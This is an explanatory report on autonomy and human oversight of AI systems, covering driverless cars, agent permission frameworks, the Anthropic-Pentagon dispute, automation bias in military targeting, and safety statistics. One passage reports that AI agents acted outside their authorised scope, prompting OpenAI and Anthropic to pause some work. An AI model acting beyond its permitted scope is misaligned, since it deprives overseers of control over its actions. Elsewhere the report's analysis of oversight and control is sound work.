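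A fault in shared software can affect every machine that runs it, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't cause other drivers to do the same. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in its construction-zone recall had the defect, and on one day seven of them drove into lanes with active construction. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since no one can retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks. Still, the risk of a shared fault is a good reason for designers to start with a small fleet, and an even better reason for an army to start with a few drones.

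Companies also worry about liability. The maker of a level 2 car may share the blame for a crash with the driver, but Waymo's taxis have no driver, and Waymo designs, owns and operates them. It may be unclear what standard the company will be judged by. When another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether an ordinary taxi would have stopped there. A careful company may therefore avoid a manoeuvre that is safe on average because it could not defend the worst result in court.

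Finally, one accident can end a whole programme. Within weeks of the 2023 crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, and the company stopped its driverless service in other cities too. General Motors gave up the taxi business at the end of 2024. The crash was not the only cause, because the state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The case therefore shows the danger of concealment as much as of accidents. A company that reports its failures may lose only one permission, as Waymo did.

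### Autonomy limited by accountability

Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil have turned this kind of restraint into a formal procedure for AI agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, that describes what it can do, and an *allowed autonomy level*, from A1 to A5, that describes what the organisation permits.

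| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a small task when someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps | Supervise, and approve or reverse its actions |
| A4 | Pursue a goal, even through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits beforehand, and deal with exceptions |
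| A5 | Run an operation within set policies | Write the policies |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether people can undo it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level, and if it is still too high at A1, the designers have to start again. The main rule is that an agent should never have more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

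ExxonMobil has applied this approach to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 because it can plan and complete the whole job, but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a bad choice of equipment once it is down a well.

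The emphasis on reversibility is sensible, but in practice people can reverse an action only if they notice it was wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible, yet they also warn that a bad repair could silently damage data quality. A supervisor who discovers the damage a month later may be able to restore the data but not undo the decisions engineers made using the damaged version.

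A bigger problem with letting an organisation set the limit by what it will answer for is that people outside the company may bear much of the harm, and a reckless company may accept responsibility for risks that its neighbours would refuse. The procedure also leaves the hardest question, whether the risk is acceptable, to each organisation's existing assessment. It could therefore make a careful company more consistent without making a careless one any safer. Two examples from the company that designed the scheme also don't show that it reduces accidents.

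### Fewer tools for agents that work alone

Designers can also make an agent safer by limiting what its tools can do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that an agent's tools should become narrower as its autonomy grows, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unsupervised if it can read outside sources but not change any official record. An agent that can submit contracts or make payments should wait for a person to start or approve each step.

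They distinguish two ways to bring a person back in. At a *checkpoint*, the agent always stops at a fixed point, such as before submitting a form. With *escalation*, the agent stops when it judges that it can't continue reliably. Escalation takes less time, but the agent won't stop for a mistake it doesn't recognise. Checkpoints are therefore better for actions that nobody can undo.

AI companies have already had to withdraw some permissions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after agents acted outside their authorised scope. Instructing agents to stay within limits is evidently not enough, so the tools and network connections have to enforce those limits too.

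### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Staged release works only if the people who understand a system's weaknesses can delay its release. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether a supplier may do this when its customer is a military.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. When it sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either, NTD reported in *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), so the two sides were arguing mainly about who has the right to decide.

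After talks failed, Defence Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. He used two laws, which allowed the government to keep the company's products out of its own military work and that of its contractors. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received this designation before. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

The case for the Pentagon is that an army can't rely on a tool if the supplier may refuse to let it work. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, says this creates operational uncertainty when the supplier is critical to a mission (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, appealed to democracy, saying that military authority belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the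 Pentagon's technology chief, had a much broader complaint than one about fully autonomous weapons. In a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles.

Anthropic replied in court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company says it is being punished for disagreeing with the administration, and that any federal contractor could face the same treatment. In October, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic in a court filing. They argued that no company could keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to the company being labeled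 a supply risk.

The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco set aside one designation, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

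On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's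 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

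Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are a good idea. The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a supplier, which is a good reason to agree on limits before signing a contract or to buy from someone else. It is a weaker reason to keep the company out of contractors' work, although the Pentagon can answer that a model that fails inside a contractor's system could also endanger an operation. If Anthropic refuses because it thinks today's models are too unreliable for such weapons, its refusal fits the staged view, since better evidence could remove that objection. An army could hold back for the same reason, but it would have to find the model's weaknesses itself or trust the supplier's account of them.

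### Whether evidence sets the pace

One worry about staged release is that each step makes the next one seem normal. After a year of driverless taxis in a city, opening the freeways may look like a small addition, even though speeds are higher and stopping is more dangerous. An army could start with guns that fire on missiles, then allow them to fire on drones, then crewed aircraft, then vehicles near a town. By the end, the reasons for accepting the first gun, such as that people had too little time to react and no civilians were present, would no longer apply.

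Waymo's history is some evidence against this, because the company or the state withdrew permission to use freeways three times in seven months. But Waymo also restored it twice after repairs that proved inadequate. The best protection is to make designers justify each new use from scratch, not just argue that it resembles the previous one. The Pentagon's directive does something like this by requiring a new review when a weapon's targets or surroundings change substantially.

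Critics can also argue that money, rather than evidence, determines how quickly companies expand autonomy. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Nine days after that report, its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. Nothing shows that the expansion caused the incident, since the cars had the same trouble in the spring. Waymo's freeway pause in May gives the critics stronger support. When Waymo announced the pause, it already said it expected to resume "soon", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but its own Safety Board did not review the fault until 1 June.

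Commercial pressure can also make companies more careful, as the end of Cruise should remind them. Waymo stopped freeway rides even in states that hadn't ordered it to, although longer routes on local roads may make its trips more expensive. But a company is more likely to decide based on sales if it hasn't set in advance what result would make it stop or continue. California's conditions for Waymo's return, as Potter reports them, list the hazards the cars must handle, including construction zones and emergency vehicles, but do not include a pass mark.

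## Can a human supervisor keep control in practice?

Meaningful human control, the American reliance on commanders' judgement and staged release all depend on a human supervisor, but there is a good deal of evidence that people are often bad at supervising machines.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about factory control rooms. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

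Experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Checking the machine's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". The company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is also unclear why the operator should overrule the computer if the company automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough.

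Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only watched the machine for a year may be as clumsy as a beginner, and he takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. He also lacks situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that, and the automation may have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

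These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because its supervisor has little to do and gets almost no practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, which could offset some of the savings on staff.

### How long drivers need to take over

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to resume control of a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph. The car sometimes prompted them to take over, though there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from 2 seconds to nearly 26. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds. At 70 mph a car travels 31 metres every second, so the median reader covered about 190 metres before taking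 over, and the slowest driver in the study covered about 800.

People respond faster when they can see that the situation is urgent, but they can take the wheel before they are fully in control of the car. In an earlier simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover. A ten-second warning therefore gives most people time to take the wheel, though perhaps not to work out what the traffic behind them is doing. Designers also can't rely on the median response time, because half of drivers are slower.

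These drivers had a request to respond to, but the driver of a level 2 car or a test car has to notice the danger without one.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

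The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in 2019 that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her switched between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

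With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, because it had been prone to false alarms and engineers did not want the car braking hard for no reason. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Drivers in the simulator typically needed more than 20 times as long. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

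Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by seeing Herzberg herself. According to the NTSB, she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch reliable automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointed at operators.

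Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her conduct was much worse than a lapse of attention, and 19 minutes is less than Bainbridge's half hour. But Uber's safety plan required one person to stay alert, shift after shift, in a car that usually needed no help. When the company resumed testing on public roads, it put two people in the front of each car.

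### People who follow bad advice

Even an alert supervisor may approve a machine's mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People may act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which they call an error of omission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, would defer to a machine on a military task. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with either seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after they had answered, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer and they could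 change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

When the advice came from AI, the people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well while practicing. Some of the changes were correct, so these percentages are not error rates.

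*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, does measure errors. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. The cadets, but not the civilians, were also more willing to change their answers for a well-tested adviser than for one still in training.

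This suggests that training may help, although the experiment can't prove that training caused the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to defer. The researchers still found the gap after adjusting for practice scores, but they ran the two surveys three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers with no combat experience. Even the cadets accepted roughly one in twelve wrong recommendations when they could see the right answer.

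The experiment also made supervision easier by having everyone commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas someone approving a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. It tested only whether people followed bad advice, not how often they would overlook a danger because the computer had not mentioned it.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. This fits Bainbridge's argument, and it means that an army may learn little from a supervisor's record with a mediocre system about how he will do with an excellent one.

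### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Training can also make automation bias worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The jet seemed to be heading for the battery. The Patriot crew checked for the signal that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the jet.

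A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat that Iraq posed.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with other units.
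- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the board thought, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had told crews after the first accident to keep their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared to threaten a battery, an officer told the crew to bring the launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order once the launchers were ready.

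The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a much heavier missile attack than the one they faced. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, so even a very rare misidentification was likely to occur eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

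The crews' gullibility is only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. A soldier with a minute to decide, a silent radio and orders to trust the computer exercises little judgement when he approves a shot. The Patriot also resembles the supervised defensive weapons that American policy now exempts from senior review. That exemption is easier to justify for a warship alone at sea than for a battery beneath a busy flight path.

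### Letting AI agents run

Many users of AI agents stop approving actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. This may be sensible, since someone who has used an agent for months knows where it tends to go wrong, and people who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands tend to stop reading them. But the figures don't measure how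 many harmful actions either group missed. Experienced users may have interrupted more because they had become more vigilant, or because they were giving the agent harder work.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in every 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of its errors reduces them from 100 to 10, provided he never overrules the machine when it is right. If he reverses 1 percent of its correct decisions, he adds 999 errors.

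| | Machine errors that get through | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer who never reverses a correct decision | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer who reverses 1 percent of correct decisions | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |

The total error rate is now about one in 100, ten times the machine's rate on its own. If all errors were equally bad, the hospital or army would do better without the reviewer.

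The two kinds of error usually aren't equally bad. If the decisions are proposed air strikes, the 90 errors that the reviewer catches might be attacks on civilians, and the 999 that he adds are lawful attacks that don't go ahead. In this example, the review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about 11 times as bad as a missed lawful one, and most people would put the ratio far higher. But when a ship is under missile attack, a wrongful refusal to fire could kill the whole crew. Whether to have a reviewer therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is in that setting, and can't be settled by the total number of errors or by a rule that a human should always check.

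Overruling the machine can also kill the people supervision is meant to protect. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

The 90 percent catch rate is generous. A reviewer who studies 50 cases a day would see one real error every 20 working days, close to the conditions under which Bainbridge says attention fails. The rate also depends on the reviewer knowing something the machine doesn't. If both rely on the same out-of-date database, he may catch none of the errors it causes, however careful he is.

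### Reviewing targets in Gaza

The most disputed example of human review is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues treat it as established that the Israeli military used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. It is much less clear how carefully people checked the results.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. They also said that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review the entire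 list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

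Israel has not published review records that would settle the matter. If the second account is right, it suggests that the most important human decision came before the individual reviews, when commanders decided how sure they needed to be before an attack, and that an officer examining one name at a time could do little to change that standard. It doesn't show that the reviews were thorough.

### The 2026 war in Iran

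The United States relied heavily on AI to select targets in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said that the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

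Reviewing that many targets properly takes a lot of people. At an hour each, the first 1,000 would take one person 125 eight-hour shifts, and at five minutes each, about ten. Schraagen notes that targeting can involve hundreds of people working for months. Before the war, 20 people in an American unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting operation that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those 2,000 presumably did clerical work that could be cut without harm, but when fewer people look at each target, there are fewer chances for someone to notice that it is wrong.

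On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. There is little doubt that the missiles were American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images that show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

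Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation gave Bloomberg most of the explanation for how the attack happened. They described an accumulation of smaller failures, including old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and overreliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). NDTV reported that intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as military. Nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the site before the attack. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, Zee News reported.

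The officials' complaint about AI is that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If they are right, this was an error of omission, because people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. The experiments with aircraft silhouettes could not detect that kind of mistake. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

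According to Military Times, other former officials say that "Humans — not AI" caused the strike, by feeding old data into Maven. In both accounts, the data was out of date, but they differ over whether relying on the software led staff to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

AI's part in the Minab strike is therefore unknown. Nobody has published evidence showing whether Maven proposed the school as a target or merely processed an entry people had made years earlier, what the reviewers saw, or how long they spent on it. A hurried staff with the same database and no AI might have made the same mistake. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because of outdated maps. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits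 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

### Designs that help

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Designers can make approval more meaningful in several ways.

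The most useful measure is to give people time to respond, and to admit when they won't have any. Bainbridge argues that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the system. Where there is time, the machine should wait for the person. Uber's software did nearly the opposite, using up the last second before it sounded the alarm.

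Reviewers also need information that the machine did not use. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that more automation could help, for example by checking each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and referring anomalies to a person. Even a crude check of this kind might have turned up a school in Minab. But it would have to serve only as a prompt to look further, because staff could come to treat a clean result as proof, as some apparently did with Maven.

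Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best defences against automation bias make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Long explanations can backfire, because people who don't follow them may trust the machine more. To encourage independent thought, an army could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the participants in the experiments had to. This takes longer, so the army might do it only for targets near civilians.

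Training should include regular practice at doing the job by hand. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general problem-solving strategies and not just a list of responses.

The simplest measure is to give each person fewer decisions. But an army that gives every reviewer a tenth as many targets must hire ten times as many reviewers or attack more slowly. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, slowing down would do less harm than commanders fear. Extra checking doesn't always help, however. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway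 and checking the computer added to their work.

### Measuring whether oversight is real

An organisation can't tell from how often its reviewers approve decisions whether they are checking them. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of them and someone who never looks at the screen approves 100 percent. A log showing that a person approved every strike is evidence that someone was present, but not that they checked the decisions.

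A better test is to plant errors. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same in exercises by adding schools and clinics to lists of proposed targets, giving reviewers the same time and information they would have in a real war. It should measure both how many planted errors they catch and how many correct proposals they reject, since either figure alone can be misleading. It should also compare the results with how the machine performs alone and how people perform without it.

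This requires a fairly large test. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 95 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, including errors of omission, where the machine gives no warning and the reviewer must find the problem unaided. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate will destroy its operators' trust, so testers should tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

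No such figures are public for the people who reviewed targets in Gaza or Iran. Armies may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but they could show them to an independent auditor and decide beforehand what share of planted errors reviewers must catch. If reviewers working at wartime speed miss most of those errors, the system is effectively autonomous and should have to meet the same standards as a weapon that picks its own targets.

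## Can a driverless car be shown to be safe enough?

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board, so the case for allowing it has to rest on evidence about the car itself. The obvious measure is how often it kills people compared with human drivers, but deaths are so rare per mile driven that a fleet can run for years without producing enough data to compare the two.

### Miles without a death

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They started from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

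Suppose a car's true death rate is *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for a very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). If a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death, a fleet that does get that far has shown with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level, and solving for *n* gives:

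*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about 3.0, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. The result is 64 million miles at 50 percent confidence and 422 million at 99 percent. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

That distance shows only that the cars are no deadlier than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles if they were as deadly as human drivers. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so they take far fewer miles:

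| What the company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

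The last row also assumes that the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need 55 years to drive 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a company whose cars halved the death rate could show an improvement in about 1.1 billion miles.

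*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The estimate of 275 million miles does not use that approximation. The paper proposes a method for fleets that have had zero to ten fatal crashes.

Another objection is that engineers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues for asking how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose simulations and track tests leave them 80 percent sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and they think the only alternative is that it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 91 percent sure. This reasoning is more realistic, but the result depends on whether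 the initial 80 percent was justified.

### Deaths in crashes the car did not cause

The 275 million miles must be free of deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet needs about 435 million miles in total if there is one death and 578 million if there are two.

At least two people have died in crashes that a driverless Waymo was involved in but does not seem to have caused. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in one of the other vehicles died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit him.

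The human figure of 1.09 covers everyone who dies on the road, including people killed in crashes with blameless drivers. A company that omits such deaths from its own record therefore has to remove them from the human record too, which police data rarely make possible. A car can also be legally blameless and still contribute to a crash, for instance by braking so abruptly that other drivers run into it.

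The comparison also depends on what is counted. Driverless Future, a blog, points out that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, and calculates 291 million miles instead. The way crashes are matched to miles has a bigger effect. When two cars collide, national statistics record one crash but include the miles of both cars, whereas a taxi company records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, although each driver has had a crash in 100 miles.

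The fair comparison is therefore with how often a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 4,895 such cases over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in four cities where Waymo operates. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To show that its rate is lower than this, a fleet needs to drive only 136 million miles if it has no fatal crashes, or 286 million if it has two.

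Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. If the two crashes above are their only fatal ones, the company is close to being able to say that its cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers in those cities, though it couldn't say how much less often. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths.

### Waymo's own figures

Since deaths are so rare, Waymo relies mainly on injuries and airbags. Its public data site covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo describes the method roughly as follows:

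1. It takes the crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and includes crashes whoever was at fault.
2. It counts a crash as serious if the police report says that anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, died or suffered an incapacitating injury.
3. It calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
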